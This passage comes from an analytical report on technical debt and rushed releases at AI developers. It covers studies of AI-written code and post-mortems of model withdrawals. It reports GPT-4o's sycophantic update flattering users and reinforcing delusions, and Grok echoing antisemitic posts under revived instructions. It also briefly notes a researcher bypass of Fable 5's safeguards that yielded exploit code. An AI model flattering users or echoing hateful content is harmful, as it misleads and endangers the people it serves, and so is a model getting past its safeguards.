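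The case for frequent release relies on developers being able to correct faults after release. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses this ability, because people who want the fault can keep using the original version. The developer can still stage such a release by first offering the model as a hosted service to a limited group, then publishing the weights if nothing goes wrong.

Faults that users like pose a different danger, because frequent releases can make them grow. If a developer widens access to a new version whenever users rate it above the old one, and users slightly prefer a model that agrees with them, each release may be a little more flattering than the last. Even if the developer tests for flattery, but ignores increases of less than 2% between consecutive versions, flattery could rise by about 27% over 12 releases without any release failing the test. A developer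 that released once a year would see the whole increase in one comparison. One that releases monthly can get the same warning by also testing each version against the model from a year earlier.

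## What debt do AI systems and AI-written code add?

Most research on code debt concerns ordinary programs that people wrote. AI developers also accumulate debt from the trained models their products depend on, which make some shortcuts harder to notice and undo, and from AI tools, which now write most of the code at some of these companies.

### Shortcuts around a trained model

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley and colleagues at Google, described the debt problems peculiar to machine learning. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (2026), by Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, summarises the argument that a small design shortcut can have wide effects through a system's data and its model's behaviour. Four of these problems are easy to picture in a chatbot service.

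Entanglement means that changing one input to a model affects how the model treats the others. Suppose a developer trains its chatbot by scoring answers for helpfulness and candour, and favouring those with the highest average. If it adds a third score based on users' ratings, helpfulness and candour each count for less in the average.

| | Helpfulness | Candour | Old average | User rating | New average |
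|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 5 | 7.3 |
| Flattering answer | 8 | 5 | 6.5 | 10 | 7.7 |

Nobody changed the candour score, but training now favours the flattering answer. OpenAI gave much the same explanation for GPT-4o's flattery after its April 2025 update. Entanglement also makes rollbacks imprecise, because the developer usually has to restore the whole earlier model, including any faults that the update had fixed.

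In a hidden feedback loop, a model influences the data that later trains it, often through another system. For example, one model might write a chatbot's answers while another suggests follow-up questions, with separate teams training them on users' behaviour. If the answers become vaguer, users click on more follow-up questions, and the second model learns to offer more of them. The first team takes the longer conversations as a sign that people like the answers, so the next version of its model gives even vaguer ones.

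A model's output can also have undeclared users: other teams or programs that rely on it without telling the team in charge. Suppose a safety team's filter gives each message an abuse score from 0 to 1. The support team finds the scores in a log and starts prioritizing complaints about messages that score above 0.8. When the safety team retrains the filter, the same messages score 0.6, so complaints about them lose priority. If the support team adjusts its threshold and the safety team then rolls the filter back, the threshold will be wrong again.

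Glue code connects a general-purpose model to the rest of a product. In a chatbot service, it might shorten long conversations, delete a stock apology the model tends to add, and prompt the model again when it returns a badly formed table. Engineers write much of this code around one model's quirks, which adds technical debt because they have to work out which parts are still needed when the company changes the model. A company that replaces its model every few weeks has to repeat this work each time.

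Bogner and colleagues later reviewed 21 studies and identified data, model, configuration and ethics debt as new types of technical debt, according to *Investigating Issues that Lead to Code Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2025). Tools that scan source code are poorly suited to finding most of these, so some researchers instead study what programmers say about their own work.

### Shortcuts that programmers admit to

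Programmers often leave comments in their code such as "TODO: fix this properly". Researchers call this self-admitted technical debt and use software to count it. Bhatia and colleagues compared 318 machine-learning projects with 318 others and found that the share of comments admitting debt was about twice as high in the machine-learning projects. *PromptDebt* (2025), which examines language-model projects, cites a similar ratio of 2.1.

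Selvanayagam and colleagues repeated the comparison in late 2025 with 159 projects of each kind and added 159 projects built on or for language models.

| | Language-model projects | Other machine learning | Other software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments that admit debt | 3.95% | 4.10% | 3.23% |
| Median time until a project's first admission | 492 days | 204 days | 1,005 days |
| Admissions later removed | 49.1% | 53.9% | 55.8% |
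| First admission in a file later removed | 4.2% | 2.8% | 4.2% |

The gap between machine learning and other software had shrunk from about 100% to 27%, and the remaining gap may not be real. Selvanayagam and colleagues read a sample of 377 comments flagged as admissions of debt in the language-model projects and found that 44% were false alarms, which would put the true share for those projects at about 2.2% of comments. They did not report the same check for the other two groups. If only 30% of the flagged comments in ordinary software were false alarms, its true share would be about 2.3%, and the difference would disappear.

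The timings are less reliable. The language-model projects date from after November 2022, so they were at most about three years old when the researchers collected them. Yet the reported median time for a file in these projects to acquire its first admission of debt is 1,144 days, which is more than three years. The other machine-learning projects were several years older, so they had more time to clean up their debt.

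The last row of the table shows that programmers eventually remove about half of all admissions but hardly ever the first one in a file. Selvanayagam and colleagues think early shortcuts become part of the structure that later code depends on. If they are right, shortcuts taken to get a first version out are the most likely to stay.

About a fifth of the admissions of debt that the researchers could classify concerned problems specific to language models. Many described workarounds for other companies' software, such as one needed because Claude 3 had no official tokenizer, the software that splits text into the units a model reads. A developer can't remove this sort of debt until its supplier releases something new. However, the classification is based on only 143 comments, and the paper's percentages vary between passages.

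Among admissions tied to a stage of development, 30% concerned running the model for users and 23% concerned its first, general training. Evaluation accounted for 8% and alignment, which includes training a model to behave as intended, for 4%. These low shares are weak evidence that safety work has little debt, because evaluation code may be a small part of these projects and programmers can't leave TODO comments about missing tests that nobody thought of.

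Admitted debt also provides little evidence about whether programmers were rushed. Pepe, Zampetti and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Deep Learning Systems*, name limited time as a reason for temporary choices, and Selvanayagam and colleagues describe teams racing for market share. Both accounts are plausible, but neither study measured how much time the programmers had.

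### The flaws AI tools add and remove

AI-written code is easier to trace than haste because many coding tools mark the changes they make. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 302,579 commits (saved sets of changes) from 6,299 fairly popular public projects. Each commit carried the signature of one of five AI tools, including GitHub Copilot, Claude and Cursor. The researchers scanned the files changed in each commit, comparing the versions just before and just after it. They attributed a flaw to the AI tool if it appeared on a line that the commit had changed, then looked for the same flaw in the project's latest version.

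| Type of flaw | Introduced | Share of total | Balance of AI commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 432,748 | 89.3% | slightly more fixed than introduced |
| Correctness issues | 28,931 | 6.0% | more introduced than fixed |
| Security issues | 22,687 | 4.7% | about 1.5 introduced for each one fixed |

About 9% of the commits introduced at least one flaw, and those that did introduced 17 or 18 on average.

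Liu and colleagues count all three types as technical debt, but only code smells fit the usual meaning. These are signs of poor design that make code harder to maintain, such as unused variables. A reference to a variable that doesn't exist is instead a fault. In one case, Copilot tidied a program for Intel's depth cameras by replacing a bare number with a named constant, which is good practice, but it didn't define the constant. The error stayed in the program for three weeks.

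Counting debt separately from faults shows that the AI tools removed 7,069 more code smells than they added, but also added faults and security weaknesses. The code-smell figure may overstate the improvement, because the researchers counted a flaw as fixed whenever it disappeared from a file, presumably even if the commit had just deleted the code around it.

Of the flaws the researchers could track, 22.7% were still there at the end. The true figure is probably higher. Two of the researchers checked 99 flaws by hand, and their reported accuracy figures imply that about one in six flaws marked as gone had survived. If the same error rate holds across the whole collection, the survival rate is roughly a third.

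Flaws more than nine months old were about as likely to remain (22.8%) as those less than three months old (21.3%). If teams repaired flaws at a steady rate, far fewer of the old ones would be left. Teams may fix most flaws within weeks and seldom return to the rest, but the older commits also came from earlier versions of the tools, which may affect the comparison.

The study has no matching set of human-written commits, so it can't show that AI tools leave more debt than people do. The nearest comparison is with the 57 Apache Java projects that Edbert and colleagues cite, where programmers fixed a little over half of the flaws within a year. AI-introduced flaws disappear quickly by that standard, but the two studies used different tools and looked for different flaws, so the comparison is weak evidence.

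### A short gain in speed

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compares 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. It dates adoption from the first appearance of a Cursor settings file and matches projects on their activity in the six months before adoption.

Their method, difference-in-differences, uses the projects that did not adopt Cursor to estimate what would have happened without it. Suppose a code scanner's warnings rise from 100 to 143 in the projects that adopted Cursor and from 100 to 110 in the others. The researchers would attribute a 30% increase to Cursor, because 143 is 30% more than the 110 warnings they would expect without it.

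Warnings rose by 30%, and code complexity, roughly the number of different routes through a program, rose by 41%. Both increases lasted, but the gain in speed was temporary. Projects added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, and the advantage was gone after two months. A further analysis linked the extra warnings and complexity to slower work later on, as one would expect if they were technical debt.

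More code brings more warnings even if its quality is unchanged, but complexity still rose after the researchers adjusted for the pace of work. A harder problem is that a team may adopt Cursor because it is about to start something big. The new work would then cause both the burst of code and the complexity, and matching projects on their past activity wouldn't reveal this. Most of the projects were also small, with a median of three contributors, and all had adopted Cursor by March 2025, when its models were much weaker than today's.

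However, a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues found no significant penalty when programmers later extended code that others had written with AI help. *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?* (Ehsani, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 sources on debt from AI-assisted programming and found no standard benchmark for measuring it. Of those sources, 73 were blogs, industry reports and similar material, which means many claims about AI and technical debt haven't been through academic review.

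### Who checks the code?

Someone has to review the code that AI tools write. In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) studied Microsoft-owned open-source projects after the preview release of GitHub Copilot in 2021, comparing projects in programming languages that Copilot officially supported with projects in other languages. New contributions needed only 2.4% more rework before the projects accepted them, but experienced core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and made 19% fewer commits of their own. Less active contributors submitted more.

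Programmers worry about losing their understanding of the code. Jahan, Alam and colleagues surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh and interviewed 20 of them for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026). The most common concern, shared by 73%, was harm to collaboration, learning or skills. Fewer than 70% worried about the long-term structure of their systems. Interviewees described AI tools making changes that nobody had requested, and requirements so vague that the tool guessed wrong. Some said AI had helped them tidy old code and write tests.

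These percentages measure how worried respondents were, not how much damage occurred. Eight of the survey's ten statements about debt were easy to agree with because they were worded to say only that something bad "may" happen. Nearly 90% of respondents said they regularly verified AI-generated code, but the survey couldn't establish how carefully they did so.

Records from one company suggest that checking becomes less thorough as output grows. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Hao He led both this study and the Cursor study. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (proposed changes that the team has accepted into the shared code).

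| | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests labelled as AI-written | almost none | about 90% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an automatic tool | 19% | 84% |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

AI accounted for only part of the doubling. After adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month, the researchers estimated that AI raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5. But the total number of pull requests more than tripled as the company grew. For every 1,000 pull requests before, there were about 3,100 at the end, and the number without human review rose about ninefold, from 110 to around 990.

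The share of the company's pull requests that were reverts, meaning changes that undo an earlier change, fell slightly. One might expect that share to rise if many more faults were getting through. This is the best evidence against the idea that AI-written code quickly ruins a product, but it fits poorly with DORA's surveys, in which greater use of AI was associated with lower stability.

### What a revert rate misses

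The number of reverts can grow even if the revert rate stays steady, just as the number of failed deployments can grow when the share that fails does not. At this company, reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold, so users may have encountered more bad changes.

Teams also repair many faults without undoing anything. Pull requests that fixed bugs grew by a factor of 2.6, faster than pull requests as a whole. AI may have given developers time to deal with old bugs, or they may have been repairing what AI had just written. He and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they had no access to the company's records of reported faults. They found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, but they couldn't see whether the fix touched the same code.

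The figures for individual developers are even less informative about quality. They measure what share of a developer's own pull requests were reverts, not how often colleagues had to undo that developer's work, so a careless programmer whose mistakes other people reverse would look no worse than a careful one.

Above all, a revert rate doesn't measure debt. The chat service with its 20-message limit pasted into three files worked, so nobody would have reverted the change. The problem came later, when someone updated the limit but missed a copy. The complexity of a company's code could therefore rise by 41%, as in the Cursor study, without any increase in reverts. Most of the AI-written code at He and colleagues' company was also less than a year old when the study ended, which left little time for shortcuts to get in the way of new work. The researchers claim only to have ruled out a sudden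 drop in quality.

### AI-written code at the AI developers

AI developers now rely on such code at least as heavily as that company does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude had written more than 80% of merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In January, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the share was 70% to 90% across Anthropic and about 90% for Claude Code, its coding tool.

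HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic conceded that the increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Lines of code are a particularly bad measure when assessing technical debt, because pasting a rule into three files counts as more output than writing it once.

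OpenAI's *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) gives a more useful account of how one team handles the debt. Starting in August 2025, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote all the code for the team's internal product. After five months, the product had about a million lines of code. The team grew from three engineers to seven. If it averaged five over 100 working days, each engineer was responsible for about 2,000 new lines a day, far too many to read carefully. The team did not require human review, and agents did most of the reviewing.

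The code soon began to deteriorate. Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the program, including bad ones, so a single shortcut could spread. At first the engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their working week, cleaning up what they called "AI slop". They couldn't keep pace, so they automated the job in three main ways:

- Automatic checks enforce a strict structure that limits which parts of the program can depend on which others.
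- A short set of written rules tells Codex, for example, to use shared code instead of writing its own version of something that already exists.
- Codex regularly scans the program for departures from the rules and proposes small repairs, most of which an engineer can review in under a minute.

Known debts go into a file kept with the code. Tornhill and Borg cite a figure of 7.2% for organisations that track technical debt methodically. If that figure is still about right, most organisations do less than this.

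Lopopolo compares technical debt to a high-interest loan, best repaid in small, frequent instalments. His approach fits the evidence that early shortcuts otherwise tend to stay. But he works for the company that sells Codex, and he gives no figures on faults or on how long changes take now compared with the start. He also says that nobody yet knows how coherent such a program will remain over years.

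The team also requires few checks on changes, on the principle that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". This may be sensible for an internal tool whose users can report a fault and have it fixed the same day, but it would be a poor rule for code that trains a model or tests it for dangerous capabilities. A fault in training code can carry over into the model, which the developer may then have to retrain, and a fault in a test can make a dangerous model look safe.

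No outsider appears to have published a measurement of the debt inside a frontier laboratory's own code. French-Owen's description of duplicated libraries at OpenAI is one engineer's recollection, and the companies' figures on AI-written code measure its quantity but not its quality. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) provides the closest outside evidence. It examined leading open-source AI projects and found that they produced more code while reviewers wrote fewer comments per line, and far fewer on code from automated accounts. These findings measure reviewers' attention rather than debt, and they cover only public code, which a laboratory may treat quite differently from its own.

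Some insiders say attention has fallen there too. OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are two people's impressions, but they suggest a kind of debt that no scanner can detect, where the code may be tidy but nobody on the team understands it well enough to change it safely.

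Bodkin and colleagues propose to measure this directly. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible for it to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they could. The auditors would only need to check a random sample. If the staff would fail on a quarter of all pieces of work, 17 audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75¹⁷ ≈ 0.99). If they would fail on only one in 20, the auditors would need 90 audits for the same chance. A company in a hurry might find even 17 too many, since each audit takes time from the engineers who are trying to finish the next release.

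## Which withdrawals by AI developers trace back to haste or debt?

After a failed release, some AI developers publish a post-mortem that explains what went wrong and what they will change. A post-mortem can link a particular failure to a particular decision, which surveys and code scans seldom do. It helps to ask the same questions about each case: whether the team had a deadline, whether it took a shortcut or built on an old one, whether it lacked a test that would have caught the fault, who noticed the fault, and how long the repair took. Each question needs its own answer because a team with a fixed launch date can still fail for reasons unrelated to the date.

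### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI's withdrawal of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o has one of the fullest public records of any withdrawal. OpenAI published two explanations within days. Later that year, the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously.

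OpenAI updated GPT-4o by testing many small training changes separately, combining them in one model and then evaluating the result. It released five major updates in the model's first year. The April update included changes to how the model learned from users' ratings, its memory of them and how recent its data was. OpenAI failed to catch the updated model's flattery because none of its tests measured it. A developer can hardly test every combination of changes, since five changes can form 26 different groups of two or more, but OpenAI did evaluate the combination it released.

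According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers built many candidate versions and ran A/B tests on the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". A team member said HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI later wrote that it had to choose between these subjective doubts and the good test results. OpenAI launched HH because trial users had liked it, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

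The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. But if the decision-makers knew of it, they overruled a warning about the fault that later led OpenAI to roll the model back.

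Outside experts drew different lessons. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, argued that OpenAI had no measurement showing that the model was behaving strangely. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the people who had noticed the problem. The Times' reporting supports Willison's view, although a sycophancy score would have been harder to dismiss than those people's impressions.

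The A/B test also counted people who returned as satisfied, a flaw that a longer trial might not have fixed. If 1,000 people try each version, and 500 return the next day to the old one and 530 to the new one, the new version appears to be 6% better at bringing people back. Even if five of the extra 30 return because the chatbot is feeding a delusion, they count as satisfied users. OpenAI had reason to suspect such a problem. In the autumn of 2024, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since lonely people may use chatbots more, but the finding made daily return a doubtful measure of benefit.

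OpenAI had other warnings. In March 2025, Sam Altman and other leaders received a large number of emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, but did not yet search conversations for signs of distress.

### Was the update rushed?

Good evidence of haste would be a launch date fixed before testing ended, a refused request for more time, or a planned test that the team dropped. Employees said the original GPT-4o launch in May 2024 had a fixed date. Neither OpenAI nor Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported anything similar for the April update, which went through OpenAI's usual tests.

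More time could still have helped. The Times reported that OpenAI was already working on sycophancy tests when HH came out, and a finished test would probably have caught the problem. But Anthropic had developed one in 2022, so OpenAI was years behind rather than weeks. OpenAI had also recently listed sycophancy among the behaviours ChatGPT should avoid, so the missing test looks more like test debt than a gap in knowledge.

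Commercial pressure is easier to establish than haste. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe OpenAI as under enormous pressure to justify its valuation, and say it measured success partly by how many people used ChatGPT and paid for it. This pressure may have influenced which version OpenAI released more than the timing of the release. A company with no deadline could have chosen HH if it judged the candidates by the same figures.

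The clearest dated target in the Times' account came too late to explain the update. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". His message linked to a memo that included a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

OpenAI mostly planned to change what it tests and who can stop a launch. It promised to add sycophancy tests, to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, and to give more weight to expert testers even when A/B results look good. It also proposed an optional early trial for some releases, which would take extra time. These promises suggest that OpenAI blamed its judgement and measurements more than its schedule, though a company might prefer that explanation whether or not it was true.

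### A rollback to another flattering model

The rollback was quick but incomplete. OpenAI began releasing the new version on 24 April, and by about 29 April it had restored the previous one, a late-March update known internally as GG. But GG was sycophantic too. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and according to the Times these included GG. OpenAI kept GG because earlier versions lacked its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

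This is the entanglement problem in practice, because OpenAI could not remove the flattery from GG without losing the better mathematics. OpenAI reversed the April update within a week but took more than three months to replace the default model with one that experts considered safer. The new model, GPT-5, came out in August. It was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking.

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. HH was fully available for only a few days, so most of these crises presumably involved other versions. A count of rollbacks would include HH but not GG, even though GG was in use for much longer.

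### Grok's retired instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X, began producing antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler on 8 July 2025. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed an update to code that ran before the language model received a post. The update had brought a set of deprecated instructions, meaning ones that xAI no longer intended to use, back into operation.

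One of these instructions told Grok not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to keep its reply engaging. xAI said the instructions together led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to echo hateful posts.

The invented example below shows how an update can revive old instructions without adding a harmful line.

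```python
# Before the update: read one named file
instructions = read("current.txt")

# After the update: read every file in the folder
instructions = read_all("instructions_folder")
```

If somebody left an old file in the folder, the second version loads it along with the current file. The old file did no harm while nothing read it, so nobody had an urgent reason to delete it. A reviewer who saw only the changed line might not know the old file existed.

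If xAI's account is right, old technical debt clearly caused this failure. The company could have deleted the instructions when it stopped using them, but it left them in, and they caused the failure later, when someone changed the code around them. xAI did not explain why the instructions were still there or why its tests had not caught the change.

The evidence of haste is weaker. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had promoted an improved Grok a few days earlier, and the company was about to launch a new model, Grok 4. The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic racist posts* quotes a post in which Grok gave the next day as the launch date. The post is unreliable because Grok was malfunctioning, but Grok 4 was available within a week. A team preparing a launch might well change shared code in a hurry. But xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language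 model, and nobody has shown that the faulty update was part of the launch.

xAI put the update live at about 11 p.m. California time on 7 July and disabled the bot 16 hours later. It said its staff noticed the bad responses on the morning of 8 July, which means that Grok stayed online for at least three hours afterwards. By late on 11 July, the company said that it had removed the old code and "refactored the entire system". Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it is supposed to do, and is the usual way to repay code debt.

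A system can still have other faults after a quick repair. On 15 July, Willison recorded that xAI had admitted two more, this time in Grok 4. When someone asked for its surname, Grok searched the internet and could pick up a joke about its earlier behaviour. When someone asked for its opinion, it might look up what Musk or xAI had said. xAI changed the prompts again. These faults came from how the model used search results, so no one could have expected the earlier clean-up to remove them.

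### Three bugs in Claude's infrastructure

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain of worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three faults in the systems that run the models, and said the company never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Only one of the faults is clearly connected to an old shortcut.

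That fault concerned how Claude picks its next word (strictly a token, which may be part of a word). The model gives each possible word a probability, and the program then chooses among the likeliest. Anthropic described the following sequence:

1. In December 2024, engineers found that Claude sometimes lost the most probable word when running on Google's chips. They added a workaround.
2. In August 2025, they traced this to calculations that used different levels of precision. For example, one step might find that the highest probability is 0.4149 while another has rounded the same word's probability to 0.41. If the program discards everything below 0.4149, it discards the best word.
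3. In late August, they released a rewrite to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed.
4. Its removal exposed a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable words. Under some conditions, the method returned completely wrong results. The workaround had been hiding this.

For eight months, the workaround hid an existing, deeper bug in the software that translates programs into instructions for Google's chips. Users encountered the bug when engineers tried to clear the technical debt. The business systems that Ramasubbu and Kemerer studied carried a similar risk, because repairs that prevented some failures made others more likely.

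Anthropic did not say that anyone was in a hurry in December 2024, and a workaround is often reasonable when the cause is unknown and users need a repair. The approximate method was also a shortcut, chosen to save computing time, and engineers kept it after most of that benefit had gone. When they looked at it again during the investigation, they found that the exact method no longer took prohibitively more computing time, and switched to it.

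The other two faults are better evidence about testing than about debt. On 5 August, a routing fault began sending 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for an upcoming feature that handles much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spreads work among its servers increased the misrouting, which reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. About 30% of people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message misrouted.

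A fault that affects 0.8% of requests is hard to find with an ordinary benchmark. If Claude normally gets 80% right on a test of 1,000 questions, about eight questions would go to the wrong servers. Failing two that it would otherwise have got right would lower its score by 0.2 percentage points, whereas chance alone would typically move it by about 1.3. At 16% of requests, the same failure rate would lower the score by four points, which a test on the live service could have detected. Anthropic ran regular evaluations, but not continuously on the live service, and afterwards promised to do so.

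The third fault, a faulty setting on some servers, made Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic released the setting on 25 August, reversed it on 2 September, and has since added a test for unexpected characters. The fault was a simple case of a missing test, though the need for that test was hardly obvious in advance.

Anthropic already used spot checks and released changes to small groups first, but the faults still got through. It said that benchmark scores held up because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and that privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. It also said that the faults overlapped and affected different platforms, which made the complaints look random. The company didn't mention a launch date or a shortage of time, although the servers involved in the routing fault were ready for a feature it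 was about to release.

Anthropic's repairs took longer than OpenAI's or xAI's. Anthropic released the routing fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and finished rolling it out to every platform on 18 September. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident log, shows that the company did not connect the problem with another model, Opus 3, until 12 September.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

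Users complained about Claude again the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blamed three changes to Claude Code and related products, and the company's handling of them shows more clearly what its tests could and could not do.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude did before it answered. The higher setting sometimes made the program appear frozen, and tests suggested that Claude was much faster and only slightly less capable at the lower one. Users disliked the change, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April. The trade-off was deliberate, so calling it a bug would be misleading.

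On 26 March, Anthropic released a change that was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it deleted the reasoning at every later step of the session, and Claude seemed to forget why it was doing things. The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments also made the fault harder to reproduce. Anthropic took 15 days to fix it.

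This case suggests that failures do not always come from skipped checks. The team ran many checks, but the fault occurred in a situation they did not cover well. Anthropic later gave Opus 4.7 the faulty code, together with related code from other parts of the system, and the model found the bug. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, did not. Claude writes most of Claude Code's own code, but Anthropic did not say whether a person or an AI tool made this mistake.

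The third change was an instruction that Anthropic released with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. It limited Claude's final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more detail, and its text between actions to 25 words. Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, and the company had begun adjusting Claude Code for it a few weeks before the launch. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no problem on the company's evaluations. A broader set of tests during the later investigation showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

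It is unclear whether this was haste, because Anthropic had a launch date but also spent weeks testing. It ran the decisive test only after users had complained, and could apparently have run it sooner, since it did so within four days of the launch. The company has since promised broader tests for every such instruction. For changes that might make Claude less capable, it also promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods", during which a change stays in limited use while staff watch for problems. These remedies add time as well as tests, which suggests that the company thought a slower release would have helped.

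All three changes were meant to reduce waiting, computing or the length of answers, so the cost of running the models may have influenced these decisions more than release deadlines did. Anthropic said it wanted to spare users long delays and help them stay within their usage limits.

### A quirk carried into the next model

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless fault that shows how debt can pass from one model to another. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, OpenAI found that ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often, usually in metaphors. The company did not consider this alarming. The usage grew, and staff investigated again after GPT-5.4 launched.

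Mentions of goblins were concentrated in ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as everything else. During training, OpenAI had used a reward signal to encourage the Nerdy style, and that signal tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit then spread to answers outside the Nerdy personality. OpenAI believes it reinforced itself, because model-written answers containing the words became training examples for later models.

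OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered its training data, but it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so the new model had the habit too. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress it.

The instruction is a workaround similar to Anthropic's in December 2024. It hides a fault without removing it, and someone has to remember why the instruction is there. Of these companies, OpenAI also comes closest to describing a schedule that moved ahead before a fault was fixed. It did not say that it was rushing to meet a date, and the goblins were too trivial a fault to justify delaying a new model. But if a developer starts training its next model before it understands a fault in the current one, a dangerous habit could pass to the new model in the same way.

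### Why Anthropic suspended Fable 5

A developer can also withdraw a model without an established fault. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cybersecurity partners. It suspended both for all customers on 12 June. Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the company was complying with a government order that cited national security.

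The order, an export control, barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut everyone out. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Willison (2026) had a program send Fable 5 a message about once a minute, and lost access at 9:59 p.m.

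According to Anthropic, the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified a number of software weaknesses and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic regarded the bypass as minor because, it said, its tests showed that several less capable models could find the same weaknesses and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

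That is the view of Anthropic, whose product the government had just shut down. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter did not give details of the concern, so outsiders can't compare the two sides' evidence. Also according to Anthropic, the government's own AI testing centre later agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

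The record doesn't show that Anthropic rushed the launch. The company said that it, the US and British governments and outside firms had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. Twenty people working full time would reach 3,000 hours in less than four weeks, so the total doesn't show that testing lasted long. Anthropic also doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams. It presented this as a sign of care. The move could also mean that the safeguards were behind schedule, but there is no evidence for that.

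More testing might have found Amazon's bypass method, but it would not necessarily have stopped the release. Anthropic had said at launch that probably no model could resist every bypass, and it was mainly looking for a universal one that would make the model help with a wide range of dangerous tasks. Nobody had reported a universal bypass by the end of June.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after withdrawing it. By then, the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The 19 days include negotiations with the government, so they don't measure how long the technical repair took.

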